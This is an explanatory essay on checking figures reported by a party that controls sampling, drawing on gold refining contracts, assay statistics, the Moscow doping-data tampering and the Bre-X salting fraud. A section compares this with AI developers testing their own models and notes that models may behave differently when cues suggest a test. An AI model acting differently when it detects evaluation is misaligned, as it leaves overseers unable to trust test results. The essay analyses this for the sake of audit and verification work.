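# Verifying Results Reported by a Party That Controls the Sampling

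## From the lot to the reported figure: who controls each stage

A gold mine usually casts its output into doré, rough bars of gold and silver with a few percent of other metals, and ships them to a refiner. The refiner weighs the bars, melts them, takes samples of the molten metal and assays the samples, which means measuring in a laboratory how much of each metal they contain. Then it tells the mine how much gold and silver it owes. Because the refiner carries out every step and must pay according to the result, the mine has to decide whether to believe the figure.

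This is an old commercial problem. Inspection and assay services for the metals trade date to the 1880s, according to *Spotlight on North American Gold & Silver Refining*, a review from the London Bullion Market Association (LBMA). The methods that miners, refiners and inspectors worked out apply beyond gold, wherever a counterparty (the other side in a deal) does the sampling, measuring and reporting. A company that tests its own AI model and publishes the scores is in roughly the same position as the refiner.

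### A shipment of doré

Under the *Refining Agreement* (2014) between the owner of the Don David mine in Mexico and a refiner in Salt Lake City, the mine ships bars of 10 to 25 kilograms, roughly 30% gold and 70% silver, with an invoice that lists each bar's weight, seal number and provisional assay. The shipment is the lot, the whole quantity about which somebody will make a claim. The refiner first checks the seals and weighs each bar on a balance with a tolerance of 10 grams. If a bar's weight differs from the invoice by more than 0.2%, the refiner holds it in a vault until the mine replies in writing. Scales can drift by accident, and the obvious fraud is to steal metal, but a refiner can also exploit the 0.2% allowance more subtly. If it tolerates a balance that reads 0.1% light, it understates the weight of every 20-kilogram bar by 20 grams without triggering the clause.

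Next the refiner melts the bars, lets the induced current stir them, skims off the slag (the crust of flux and impurities) and draws five pin samples. Yamak and Somppi (2018), in *Best-Practice Considerations for Bullion Handling*, describe the tool, a sealed glass tube with a vacuum inside and a weak spot that breaks on contact with the molten metal, so that the vacuum draws the metal up. The pins make up the primary sample, the first material that anyone takes from the lot, and every later measurement depends on them. Each pin is a split, a portion for one purpose: two go to the refiner's laboratory, one goes to the mine, and the refiner keeps two in reserve in case of a dispute.

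Melting can leave gold unevenly distributed in a bar. Larry Fell, advising jewellers on the trade website Ganoksin, gives the example of a bar that reads 50% gold at the top and 62% at the bottom, and says nobody can rely on the sample until the two readings agree. Impurities make an even melt harder to get. Murray, in *Deleterious Metals & Their Impact on Splitting Limits & Assay Exchanges*, compared doré of about the same gold content from two mines with the same owner. One mine's doré contained 3% arsenic and 0.65% lead, and repeat assays of it varied, on average, seven times as widely as repeat assays of the cleaner doré.

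Those are accidents. A biased choice would be to dip the tube where the metal holds less gold, or to leave gold in the slag without counting it. Under the Don David contract, the refiner must remelt the slag, add any metal it recovers to the weight, and keep the slag until the two sides agree on the assays. Fraud at this stage means swapping the sample or tampering with it, as someone did with the drill samples of Bre-X, a Canadian exploration company, in the 1990s.

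Preparation turns a split into something a laboratory can measure. For ores and scrap, this involves crushing and grinding, and Esbensen and Vogel (2023), in *Unsubstantiated complacency re. the “assay exchange” paradigm*, mention two ways to lose metal in the process: gold smears onto the grinding equipment, and somebody throws out the pieces that are too hard to crush. Discarding those pieces may be careless or deliberate, and a dishonest preparer can also dilute the material. Doré is usually measured by fire assay, in which the laboratory melts the sample with lead and fluxes, separates out the precious metal and weighs it. The laboratory may misread the balance by mistake, but it has discretion over whether to repeat the assay. Murray's firm, Asahi Refining, ran repeats or extra samples on 80% of the arsenic-rich lots, with good reason, because the first results scattered so much. But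 a laboratory that decides when to repeat also decides when to stop, and if it stops whenever the result suits its owner, the reported figure will be biased in the owner's favor. In the crudest fraud, the assayer makes up the result without doing an assay.

The refiner then calculates how much gold to credit to the mine. A 20-kilogram bar at 30% gold contains 6 kilograms of gold, and the Salt Lake City refiner credits the mine with 99.925% of it, or 5.9955 kilograms. The contract fixes that percentage, but the weight can leave more room for judgement. Under Heraeus' *Refining Conditions* (2022), the settlement weight is what remains after the refiner subtracts its samples, any material it removed, and the losses from its own customary drying, melting and ignition. A clerk can make an honest mistake at this stage, and a refiner can overstate the losses to its own benefit.

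The last stage is the report, which a refiner can falsify even after doing everything else properly. According to Recycling Today's *RI Precious Metals Company Pleads Guilty to Charges*, the lawyer for Gannon & Scott, a Rhode Island company, admitted that the company had prepared settlement sheets showing less precious metal than it found in customers' scrap, and had paid the customers based on those lower figures. The company agreed to pay $291,180 in restitution.

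### Precision and bias

Suppose a melted lot contains exactly 30.00% gold. Laboratory A assays it four times and gets 29.7, 30.2, 30.4 and 29.7, which average 30.00. Laboratory B gets 29.79, 29.81, 29.80 and 29.80, which average 29.80. B is much more precise, meaning that its repeated measurements are closer to each other. But B also has a bias, an error that pushes results in one direction and does not average out.

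Ordering more assays reduces the random error in A's average but not B's shortfall of 0.20 percentage points. A's results have a standard deviation *s* of about 0.36 points, and the random error in the average of *n* such results is *s*/√*n*, or about 0.18 points after four assays and 0.04 after a hundred.

A steady shortfall also accumulates, whereas random errors fall on both sides and largely cancel. On a 20-kilogram bar, 0.20 points is 40 grams of gold, worth about $2,500 at the price of roughly $62,000 per kilogram that Esbensen and Vogel used in 2023. The Don David mine expected to ship at least 1,200 kilograms of doré a year, so a steady 0.20-point shortfall would lose it 2.4 kilograms of gold annually, worth nearly $150,000.

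Laboratory B may not be at fault. If the pins came from a badly stirred part of the melt that contained 29.80%, B measured them almost perfectly, and a second laboratory testing a neighbouring pin would confirm the result.

### How far back a check reaches

In general, **a check covers only the stages after the checker takes control.** A mine that asks only for the refiner's weights and assays can only redo the multiplication. If it takes its own pin to its own laboratory, it can test the refiner's measurement, calculation and report, but not the melt. That would be enough to expose settlement sheets like Gannon & Scott's.

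If the lot holds 30.00% but the pins hold 29.80%, the refiner's laboratory might find 29.81% and the mine's 29.79%. In an assay exchange, where the two sides disclose their results to each other at the same time, this counts as excellent agreement. They settle on 29.80%, and the mine loses 0.20 percentage points because both laboratories accurately measured pins that didn't match the lot.

Esbensen and Vogel raise this objection to the whole practice. They point out that two errors arise before any analysis, one when somebody draws the primary sample from an uneven lot and another when somebody divides that sample. An uneven division can show up as a difference between the two laboratories' results, though neither side can tell it from a laboratory error. A bad primary sample causes no such difference, because both laboratories work on metal from the same draw. Esbensen and Vogel offer no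 measurements of how large the resulting losses usually are, and Vogel works for an inspection firm, so their warnings about hidden costs call for some caution, but their point about the primary sample does not depend on the size of the losses.

To check the earlier stages, the mine needs someone at the furnace. The Don David contract lets it send a representative at its own expense. 911Metallurgist's *Gold Refining Contract* has the representative inspect the shipment before anyone opens it, watch the weighing, melting and sampling, and take away the mine's portion in person. The refiner still takes the sample, and its sampling is "final for all contractual purposes" whether or not a representative attends. But a representative who is there can see if the refiner samples a different pot and, if they know the work, can object to a bad melt.

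LBMA applies the same reasoning to the refiners it monitors. Its *Proactive Monitoring Procedures and Criteria* requires a refiner to submit a dip sample from a commercial melt to two referee laboratories. A supervisor must witness the dipping, since the refiner could otherwise choose which metal to send.

Other customers enter the process later or have almost no part in it. Under Umicore's *Guideline for Resolving Refining Settlement Discrepancies* (2024), the refiner takes the samples, runs the assay and proposes a settlement, which stands unless the customer disputes it within 15 days. The customer receives a sample only on request. ABC Refinery's *Refining Terms* (2020) make the refiner's own assay the "sole determinant" of the final outturn, so the customer's assay does not count, however good their laboratory is.

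### How an AI developer tests its own model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of data, not from rules an engineer wrote, so its developer finds out what it can do largely by trying it. An evaluation does this in an organised way, with a set of tasks, such as answering chemistry exam questions or repairing broken programs, and a method of scoring the results. Developers run evaluations to show that a model is useful and to find out whether it is dangerous, for instance whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. They publish results in a system card, a document that describes a model and the tests they ran on it.

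*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial and the complete record of that attempt a transcript. A grader scores the attempt, and may be a piece of code, a human expert, or another language model with a written marking scheme. The test is run on one checkpoint, a version of the model saved during or after training. The harness is the software that supplies prompts and tools, limits the time and the tokens (the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes), and does the scoring. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, for example by rewording the prompts or allowing longer reasoning.

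These parts line up with the refiner's stages.

| Stage | Gold | Developer-run AI evaluation | A choice that can tilt the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot | The shipment of doré | The intended uses of the model | Claiming more uses than the tests touch |
| Primary sample | Pins from the melt | The chosen tasks, checkpoint and settings | Picking tasks that suit the model |
| Material to be measured | Splits, after preparation | Transcripts | Discarding runs as faulty |
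| Measurement | Fire assay | Grading | A lenient or a strict grader |
| Calculation | Weight × assay × payable share | Combining grades into a score | Counting the best of several attempts |
| Report | Settlement sheet | Published system card | Leaving out unwelcome results |

The developer controls every row, and honest error is possible in each. For example, Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the user a better result than the grader expected. When calculating the result, the developer can choose among very different figures. If a model succeeds in 75% of its trials at a task, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. All three percentages are correct, so a reader learns very little from the reported figure without knowing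 which one it is.

The step from sample to lot is just as easy to miss. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. A score on the fixed set measures only the sample. On reporting, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

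A refiner's interest is also simpler than a developer's. The refiner gains from a low figure, while a developer may want a high score on the programming test used to sell the model and a low one on the test for dangerous abilities. Elicitation affects both scores. Unlike gold content, a model's score often rises when the tester tries harder, so a half-hearted test can make a model look safer than it is.

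A model also differs from a lot of doré in that it can be copied exactly, which helps the checker. Once the refiner has processed the doré, only the reserve pins remain. A developer can run a copy of the model again next week, or let an outsider run it, so a checker can in principle draw a fresh primary sample. The developer still decides who gets access and to which checkpoint, and the second run will not match the first exactly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, notes that outputs vary even when testers set the model's randomness to zero, and that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A modest gap between two scores is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty.

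A model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, whereas gold has the same composition whether or not anyone is assaying it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats this as a threat to the validity of results, since real users are unlikely to supply such cues. Testers can search the transcripts for remarks that show the model recognised the test, but the absence of a remark does not show that it didn't. So even if an outside evaluator chose the tasks, held the checkpoint and ran the harness, satisfying the rule at every stage, the transcripts might still not represent the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

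## Re-testing the counterparty's own samples and records

A mine that sends nobody to the furnace still gets a pin sample, a settlement sheet and perhaps the laboratory's worksheets from the refiner. Checking these takes a few assays and some arithmetic, which costs far less than sending a representative but can verify less.

### Control samples and a second laboratory

Anyone who pays a laboratory can test it with control samples, whose results the customer can check against a known value or another result. The customer sends them unmarked, in the same bags and number sequence as the ordinary samples, because a laboratory that recognises a control sample can take more care over it than over the rest of the batch.

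For a duplicate, the customer divides one portion in two and gives the halves unrelated sample numbers. If they come back at 29.7% and 30.4% gold, the laboratory's precision is poor or somebody mixed up the labels. Duplicates also make it harder for an assayer to invent results, since he doesn't know which two samples have to agree. They don't reveal a steady bias, because Laboratory B, which reads 29.80% for metal that holds 30.00%, will read 29.80% both times.

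A blank is material with practically no gold in it, such as barren quartz, and it works best straight after a rich sample. If the laboratory finds gold in the blank, dirty equipment has carried metal over from one sample to the next. But a laboratory that loses or under-reports gold will still get the blank right, because the blank contains practically none.

To find a bias, the customer needs a certified reference material. This is a powder or alloy whose content other laboratories have established, with a certificate that gives the value and its uncertainty. Laboratory B would report 29.80% every time for a standard certified at 30.00%. The standard has to resemble the real samples, since a laboratory that measures clean alloy accurately may get wrong results on doré high in arsenic. A powdered standard is already ground, so it cannot show whether the laboratory loses gold while crushing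 and grinding.

The mine can hide control samples only among samples that it submits itself, but the refiner's laboratory assays pins that the refiner drew. The mine can ask that laboratory to assay a known standard, but then the laboratory knows that it is being tested. The mine can, however, freely send its own pin to a second laboratory and check that laboratory with control samples. A clear difference between the two results then points to a problem with the refiner's measurement or its report. Agreement counts for less if both laboratories use the same method. In fire assay, for instance, a little silver soaks into the porous cup along with the lead, and two laboratories that fail to correct for the loss will agree on a figure that is too low.

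Laboratories also compare their results in round robins, where an organiser sends portions of one material to many laboratories. Esbensen and Vogel explain that a good record in these trials does not show that a commercial result is reliable, because organisers often grind the material finer than traders do and may check that the portions match before sending them out. The laboratories therefore never receive the uneven material that a trader has to sample and divide.

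### How much of the error comes from sampling

If the errors at each stage are independent of each other, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

total variance = primary sampling variance + splitting variance + measurement variance

Suppose a smelter buys ore and samples it. Drawing the primary sample introduces a random error with a standard deviation of 8% of the true grade, dividing the sample adds 3%, and the assay adds 1%. The variances of 64, 9 and 1 sum to 74, so the total error is the square root of 74, or 8.6%. If the mine pays for a laboratory that makes no errors, the total error falls to 8.5%. If the smelter instead draws two separate primary samples, assays both and averages the results, the variance halves to 37 and the total error falls to 6.1%.

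The mine could not discover the full error by comparing splits, because they all share the error of the primary sample. It would calculate an error of about 3.2% per result (the square root of 9 + 1) from the differences between splits, when the real error is 8.6%. Comparing splits also fails to detect tampering with the primary sample. If the smelter dilutes that sample before dividing it, every split will be wrong by the same amount, and the mine's own laboratory will confirm the false grade.

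The mine can separate the three variances by using duplicates from each stage. Repeat assays of one split give the measurement variance. Comparing different splits of the same sample adds the splitting variance, and comparing two primary samples from the same lot adds the primary sampling variance. For that last comparison, the mine depends on the smelter to draw the second sample the same way it drew the first.

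Part of the primary error is unavoidable in any material made of particles. Pierre Gy, a French engineer who began to study the sampling of ores around 1950, worked out how large this part is. His theory of sampling starts from the case in which every particle in the lot has the same chance of ending up in the sample. Even then the sample will hold a few grains of gold too many or too few, and Gy called the result the fundamental sampling error. Its variance is

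*s*² = *c* · *f* · *g* · *l* · *d*³ · (1/*m* − 1/*M*)

where

- *s* is the standard deviation of the error, as a fraction of the true grade;
- *m* is the mass of the sample and *M* the mass of the lot, in grams;
- *d* is the size of the largest particles in centimetres, usually the sieve opening that lets 95% of the material through;
- *f* describes the particles' shape: 1 for cubes, about 0.5 for most ground rock;
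- *g* describes the range of sizes: about 0.25 for ground material that nobody has sieved into sizes;
- *l* describes how far the gold has come free of the rock, from 0 for gold spread evenly through every particle to 1 for separate grains;
- *c* describes the composition, in grams per cubic centimetre. If the gold makes up a fraction *a* of the mass, *c* = ((1 − *a*)/*a*) × ((1 − *a*) × density of gold + *a* × density of rock). In a low-grade ore this comes to almost exactly the density of gold divided by *a*.

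For a large lot of ore with 5 grams of gold per tonne, ground to 0.1 millimetres so that the gold lies free, *a* is 0.000005, *c* is 19.3/0.000005, or 3.86 million, and *d*³ is one millionth. The product of the first five factors is about 0.48 grams, and 1/*M* is too small to matter. For a 30-gram portion, a common amount for one fire assay, *s*² is 0.48/30 and *s* is 12.7%. The error is this large because 30 grams of this ore contain 150 micrograms of gold, no more than about fifteen of the largest grains, so one grain more or less changes the result noticeably. A one-kilogram sample reduces the error to 2.2%. With coarser grinding, to 0.2 millimetres, the 30-gram portion would have an error of 36%, because *s*² is proportional to *d*³.

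The factor *l* is hard to measure in gold ores, so these figures are rough, but they allow a quick check on paper. A seller who claims to know the grade of this ore within 1% needs a sample of nearly five kilograms, so if the sampling record shows 200 grams, the claim cannot be right. The formula applies to particles, not to well-stirred molten metal, where the danger is poor mixing. It also gives only the error of a correct procedure. If the scoop never reaches the bottom of the pile, or the dust blows away, some particles cannot be selected, and no formula gives the size of the resulting bias.

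### Would a contract clause fix the sampling?

In these terms, Esbensen and Vogel's objection is that commercial settlement leaves out the largest of the three variances and treats any two assays that are close enough as if they were centred on the lot's true content. A third laboratory doesn't help, because its sealed portion comes from the same primary sample. Esbensen and Vogel suppose that traders accept this because they want their money quickly and expect overpayments and underpayments to even out.

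Random errors average out over many lots. If a party trades a hundred lots, each with a random error of 8%, the error in the average is 0.8%. A mine with ten shipments a year benefits less from this than a refiner with thousands. Errors from a badly placed sampling point don't average out, because they bias every shipment the same way.

Esbensen and Vogel propose adding one sentence to every trade contract, requiring that all sampling and division comply fully with Gy's theory and that the parties document it fully. They write that this "will solve all problems". The clause would help considerably if the sampler is honest but has poor equipment. It gives the other side grounds to reject a sample scooped from the top of a heap, and it forces someone to record how large the sample was and how finely they ground it.

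Re-testing is much less useful when the sampler is dishonest. Nobody can tell from a jar of powder whether it represents the lot, because that depends on how the sampler filled the jar. The evidence for that is the documentation, which the sampler writes under the proposed clause, so a smelter can swap the sample and still file a perfect record of the one it threw away.

One marine-fuel clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Sampling Clause in Contracts*, a collection of contract wording, requires the seller to follow an international guideline on fuel sampling but lets the seller alone choose the point where the sample is taken. The clause also requires the seller to invite the buyer to watch, which probably protects the buyer more than the guideline does. Gafta, the grain trade association, regulates the people as well as the procedure. Its rules provide for superintendents from an approved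 register, whose main business is inspection and who must work free from commercial or financial pressure. The buyer or the seller still appoints them, so some pressure remains.

If a contract makes an independent inspector's finding final, a sampling error can be hard to challenge. The Court of Appeal's *Septo Trading Inc. v Tintrade Ltd* (2021) quotes a cargo contract under which an independent inspector either determines the quality at the loading port or witnesses the port authorities doing so. The result binds both sides "save fraud or manifest error". A buyer who suspects that the sample came from the wrong part of the tank would have trouble using either exception, because such an error need not involve fraud and is unlikely to be manifest from the certificate.

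### Reconciling the reported figures with the metal

Records can sometimes reach further back than any split. Gold doesn't vanish, so over any period

metal received + opening stock = metal delivered + closing stock + losses

If a refinery receives 10,000 kilograms of gold from its customers in a year and assays all of it the way Laboratory B does, at 29.80% instead of 30.00%, its settlement sheets will add up to 9,933 kilograms, and it will be left with up to 67 kilograms that it never credited to anyone. The surplus appears whether the laboratory misread the pins or the pins held too little gold, because the uncredited gold is still in the melt. Finding the surplus by mass balance requires the whole refinery's books, which an auditor can see but a single customer can't.

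Mines do a similar calculation, called reconciliation, to check claimed grades against recovered metal. If a plant treats 100,000 tonnes of ore at 5 grams per tonne, the ore contains 500 kilograms of gold, and at 90% recovery the plant should pour 450. If it pours only 380, the ore may have held only 4.2 grams per tonne, the plant may have recovered only 76%, or somebody may have stolen the difference. The calculation can't show which. It also misses small gaps. If the tonnage, the grade and the recovery are each uncertain by 2%, the expected output is uncertain by about 3.5%, or 16 kilograms, so a shortfall of 5 kilograms would go unnoticed.

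Reconciliation is also possible only after the plant has processed the metal. Investors in Bre-X could not use it, because no mine ever produced gold to compare with the company's drill results. A counterparty that supplies every figure in the balance can make them all agree, so the checker needs at least one figure from another source, such as a bank's receipt for the gold it bought or a railway's record of the weight it carried.

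### The Moscow laboratory's data

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees anti-doping rules in international sport, had such an outside entry when it examined the Moscow laboratory that tested Russian athletes' urine. In 2016 Richard McLaren, investigating for WADA, described how the laboratory hid positive results. When a first screening suggested doping, a go-between found out whose sample it was, and a deputy sports minister decided whether to "save" the athlete. If he chose to, the laboratory stopped the analysis, reported a negative result to WADA and changed its own database to match.

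In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of part of that database, covering January 2012 to August 2015. According to The Sports Integrity Initiative, a news website, the copy came from a 3 September 2015 database dump. The copy contained suspicious screening results that the laboratory had neither reported nor followed up. WADA then reinstated RUSADA, the Russian anti-doping agency, on the condition that the authentic data be delivered. In January 2019 WADA's experts copied more than 23 terabytes of data in Moscow. The Moscow Times' *WADA to Begin Assessing Russian Doping Data* (2019) reports that there were more than 1.5 million files and describes how WADA rebuilt the laboratory virtually to pair the data with the instruments.

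After the first comparison, WADA said that "a very high percentage" of the data was authentic and matched its own copy, in a statement that The Sports Integrity Initiative quoted. By November, WADA (2019) reported that hundreds of presumptive positive results in the 2015 copy were missing from the 2019 one, and that somebody had deleted or altered the underlying files. The two announcements are compatible because a falsifier has to change only the entries that matter. A high rate of agreement between two databases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with one of them.

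The details are in the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), the award in the dispute that followed. In 2013, one athlete's record showed a ratio of testosterone to a related hormone above 4 to 1. In January 2019, somebody changed it to 2.3 to 1, below the level that calls for further investigation. Somebody also removed 25 of some 11,000 messages between laboratory staff. The 25 implicated a man who was by then a witness for the Russian side, and a checker who compared 100 messages at random would have had about a one-in-five chance of hitting any of them. Somebody also planted messages that made the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, look like an extortionist.

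RUSADA's forensic expert, Paul Wang, objected that WADA's whole analysis assumed the whistleblower's 2015 copy was genuine. WADA's experts answered with deleted files they had recovered from the Moscow disks. Deleting a file often removes only the computer's reference to it, and the contents stay until something overwrites them, so the experts could recover large parts of the database that somebody had replaced around 8 January 2019. Wherever the 2015 and 2019 copies differed over an adverse finding, the recovered tables agreed with the 2015 copy. The experts also found a deleted backup from 6 January that still held the incriminating results and one from 9 January that did not, which narrowed the date of the alteration to those three days.

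Other traces did not depend on the whistleblower. The system administrator had deleted more than 450 database backups, supposedly to free space, though the disk was already about 93% empty. He had set the system's clock back to 2015 before making changes, then removed the commands from the logs. Some of the forged messages were longer than the originals, so the database had split them in two, which it did with no other messages. The Russian authorities claimed that three disks had been in constant use, but WADA's investigators found that all the activity on each disk was dated to a single day (The Sports Integrity Initiative, 2019).

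The Investigative Committee of Russia, which controlled the laboratory at the time, said its own examination had shown the files to be genuine. RUSADA did not deny what the administrator had done, but called it routine maintenance that had changed no test results. The arbitrators found the manipulation proven even without the 2015 copy, and used that copy mainly to corroborate some of the altered messages. WADA did not accuse RUSADA itself of making the changes. RUSADA (2021) still rejected the findings as one-sided, though it did not challenge the award.

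So the outside copy mattered mostly because it showed the investigators where to look. It also let sports federations pursue individual cases. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2020/A/6834 Svetlana Sleptsova v. International Biathlon Union (IBU)* (2024), the biathlon federation relied on WADA's copy for data on a 2013 urine sample that the laboratory had not reported as positive. The copy could not restore everything, because the administrator had overwritten parts of the disks with zeros, and nobody knows what those parts had contained. The Russian news agency TASS, citing WADA's compliance committee, reported that the manipulation had made it impossible to investigate 145 of 298 athletes.

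Comparing databases would also have failed to detect the other scheme McLaren described, at the laboratory for the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. At night, people passed bottles of athletes' urine through a hole in the wall and replaced the contents with clean urine. The laboratory could then measure the clean urine accurately and record the true result, and a copy of its data from the same evening would have matched the original in every entry.

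## Obtaining a sample the counterparty did not choose

At Sochi the fraud happened before the measurement, so an accurate laboratory gave no protection. The same was true of Bre-X Minerals, a Canadian exploration company that persuaded investors in the 1990s that it had found the century's largest gold deposit. An independent laboratory correctly measured the gold in Bre-X's samples, but somebody had added that gold before the laboratory received them.

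### How the gold got into Bre-X's samples

Bre-X began working at Busang, in Indonesian Borneo, in October 1993. Its last estimate was 889 million tonnes of ore at 2.5 grams of gold per tonne, according to The Northern Miner's *Falsification and misrepresentation taint Bre-X*. That is about 2,200 tonnes of gold, or 71 million ounces. The stock market valued the company at $6 billion at its peak, according to *Bre-X Collapses* (Maclean's, 1997).

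The estimate was based on drill core, the long cylinder of rock that a hollow bit cuts out. Exploration companies usually split the core lengthwise, send one half for assay and keep the other for later checks. Bre-X kept only a 20-centimetre piece from every two metres and crushed the rest. John Felderhof, who ran its exploration, said that splitting the core would lose too much gold. The Northern Miner's *Bre-X’s credibility undermined as suspicions mount* (1997) points out that drilling is far rougher on rock than splitting, so it would have lost even more. Half of a two-metre length would also have weighed about 7 kilograms, enough for nine of the 750-gram portions that the laboratory analysed.

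Core that Bre-X's geologists classed as mineralised left the site in bags. According to Business Standard's *Jungle Hideaway For Salting Operation*, the bags travelled for a day and a half by barge to the river port of Samarinda, stayed in storage there for several weeks, and then went on to a laboratory in Balikpapan. A Canadian geologist who noticed the bags piling up accepted the explanation that the laboratory had a backlog, but Maclean's reports that it had none. Strathcona Mineral Services, the consulting firm that later audited the project, suspected that someone salted the samples (added gold to them) at Samarinda. Less than a kilogram of gold would have been enough to salt all of the 25,000 to 30,000 samples from the supposedly rich Southeast zone, since a 13-kilogram sample needs only 32.5 milligrams to assay at 2.5 grams per tonne.

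Strathcona cleared the laboratory, Indo Assay, which had correctly measured the gold in the samples it received. Bre-X had also sent check samples to other laboratories, whose results agreed with Indo Assay's because they were measuring the same salted material.

Outside experts didn't find the fraud either. Kilborn, an engineering firm, calculated the size of the deposit, but it had only compiled Bre-X's numbers. In March 1996, Bre-X's chief geologist, Michael de Guzman, showed a mining convention that Kilborn's figures were even higher than his own, and many investors took Kilborn's work for an independent audit.

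In October 1996, Bre-X commissioned a review of its work from MRDI, a well-known minerals auditing firm. MRDI's four reviewers included a specialist in sampling coarse gold, and their brief listed 18 subjects, including sample collection, sample preparation and repeat assays. *Some new perspectives on Busang's red flags*, a commentary in The Northern Miner, quotes their conclusion that "the exploration work is being done to a high standard". The commentary, written by a geologist whom Felderhof's lawyers had retained, offers the review as evidence that the fraud was hard to notice. That may be right, but the brief did not include drilling a hole. MRDI could approve the drilling, the logs and the laboratory work because the fault was not in any of them.

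The salters also understood the geology. In The Northern Miner's *Busang criticisms led to distortion* (2002), the same geologist points out that the reported grades fell steadily towards the surface, which fitted the lack of gold in surface rock. Three consulting firms analysed how the grades varied from place to place, and he considers the pattern typical of a real deposit. Anyone who tested the data for plausibility would have been reassured.

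### The gold grains and the repeat assays

In July 1996 Normet, a metallurgical consulting firm, told Bre-X that the gold grains were mostly 0.1 to 0.4 millimetres across and "mostly rounded with beaded outlines". River (alluvial) gold is often coarse and rounded because water wears it down, whereas gold from solid rock tends to be wiry. According to The Northern Miner, Colin Jones, a geologist at the US mining company Freeport-McMoRan, later called Normet's wording "the best description of an alluvial gold grain ever written". Normet also recovered 91% of the gold by gravity alone, which is unusually high for hard-rock gold.

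This evidence is open to reasonable objections. The geologist retained by the defence notes that the mineralogist behind Normet's description had called only one of ten grains "beaded" and another "rounded", and that a pilot plant treating 27 tonnes of core recovered only 49% of the gold by gravity. Abbott (2007), in *The Not-So-Red Flags at Busang*, accepts that the samples were false but argues that crushing and grinding quickly change the shape of gold grains, so rounded grains in crushed core prove little. The grains were a good reason to investigate further, but they could not settle whether the samples were false.

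The repeat assays were a better clue until Bre-X changed its method. The Northern Miner's *Fire-assay checks should be prescribed* describes how, in early 1994, de Guzman noticed that duplicate fire assays disagreed and asked for a way to make the results reproducible. They disagreed because each portion contained so few gold grains. At 2.5 grams per tonne, a 50-gram portion contains 125 micrograms of gold. If the gold is in grains 0.2 millimetres across, each weighing about 80 micrograms, a portion holds one or two grains on average, and about a fifth of portions hold none.

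Bre-X switched to dissolving the gold out of 750-gram portions with cyanide. These hold about 23 grains of gold on average, which cuts the random error from roughly 80% to 21%. The duplicates then agreed much better, which weakened the clue. But an honest company with a coarse-gold deposit would have had the same scatter, and would have been right to use larger portions. The Northern Miner's proposal that companies publish fire-assay checks alongside other methods would have revealed coarse gold early, but not where it came from.

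The records also contained clues. In about 4,000 cases, Bre-X gave the same number to two different samples, one from the core it shipped and one from the core it processed at Busang. The core that stayed at Busang always assayed low, so the gold appeared only in samples that had passed through Samarinda. There was an innocent explanation, since Bre-X had classed the core it kept at Busang as poor to begin with.

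The strongest evidence was in the 20-centimetre pieces. Barrick Gold, another large mining company, assayed some in December 1996 and found little gold, while samples that had gone through Samarinda gave better results. Barrick raised the discrepancy with Felderhof but had to leave the site before it could drill. Abbott cites a comparison of 135 such pieces with the original assays, which put the probability that both came from the same distribution at 10⁻⁴⁰. Enough evidence therefore survived the crushing of the core to show the discrepancy to anyone who was allowed to assay the remaining pieces.

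A private investigation concluded that de Guzman, who died in March 1997, had salted the samples, The Independent reported. Felderhof denied any involvement, and in 2007 an Ontario judge acquitted him of insider trading and misleading disclosure. The judge found that the company's statements were false but that Felderhof had taken reasonable care, and relied heavily on the fact that so many other professionals had seen nothing wrong (see The Northern Miner's *Felderhof acquitted*). But when experts all work from the same bags of rock, a dozen of them provide little more evidence about the gold than one does.

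### The twin holes

Freeport agreed in February 1997 to become Bre-X's partner, subject to its own investigation. According to The Northern Miner's commentary on Felderhof's trial, Freeport's geologists soon found that Bre-X, the laboratory and Kilborn had databases with different numbers of samples, and that check assays on the crushed core varied too much to use. The geologists then drilled seven holes, including four twin holes about 1.5 metres from earlier Bre-X holes and pointing in the same direction. Bre-X had reported 1.3 to 5.7 grams of gold per tonne for the rich intervals corresponding to the seven holes. Over comparable lengths, none of Freeport's assays exceeded 0.06 grams per tonne.

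Freeport's cyanide and fire assays agreed, which counted against some analysts' theory that it had used the wrong assay method. Some also thought that somebody had swapped its core for barren rock. Chance was a poor explanation too. Coarse gold is patchy, so a single barren twin would prove little, but even if each twin had a one in five chance of missing the gold, all four would miss it only once in 625 tries.

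Bre-X responded with more assays. Kilborn sent crushed core from the old samples to Indo Assay and two Canadian laboratories, and all three found similar amounts of gold. Bre-X had also hired Strathcona, whose head, Graham Farquharson, at first thought tampering "most unlikely" because there were so many samples. Strathcona drilled six holes beside earlier Bre-X holes and followed Bre-X's procedure closely, except that it sawed the core in half and guarded the samples against tampering. It also sent its samples to three laboratories, including Indo Assay. The highest result was 0.3 grams per tonne by fire assay and 0.16 by cyanide, and the laboratories again agreed.

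These two exercises are nearly a controlled experiment. Each used three competent laboratories, including the same one in Balikpapan. They reached opposite conclusions because Kilborn took its material from Bre-X's bags, while Strathcona collected its own from the ground.

Strathcona took its first 175 samples from the places where Bre-X's results gave the best chance of finding gold, so nobody could blame poor results on an unlucky choice. If the samples had contained gold, however, they would have overstated the average grade, and Strathcona would have needed the remaining 1,120 metres of core to estimate it. Testing the counterparty's best examples can show whether a claim is true at all, but estimating an average requires a representative sample.

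Strathcona's verdict applied to the Southeast zone. Local miners have since found real gold in Busang's Central zone.

### Lot inspection and submitted samples

US grain inspectors call the kind of test that Indo Assay performed a submitted-sample inspection, and they distinguish it from an official lot inspection. USDA's *Methods and order of performing official inspection services*, from the 2008 edition of the department's regulations, bases a lot inspection on representative sampling of the entire lot and a submitted-sample inspection on whatever sample the customer sends in. An inspector with the same training and equipment can therefore be equally accurate about a shipload or a bag.

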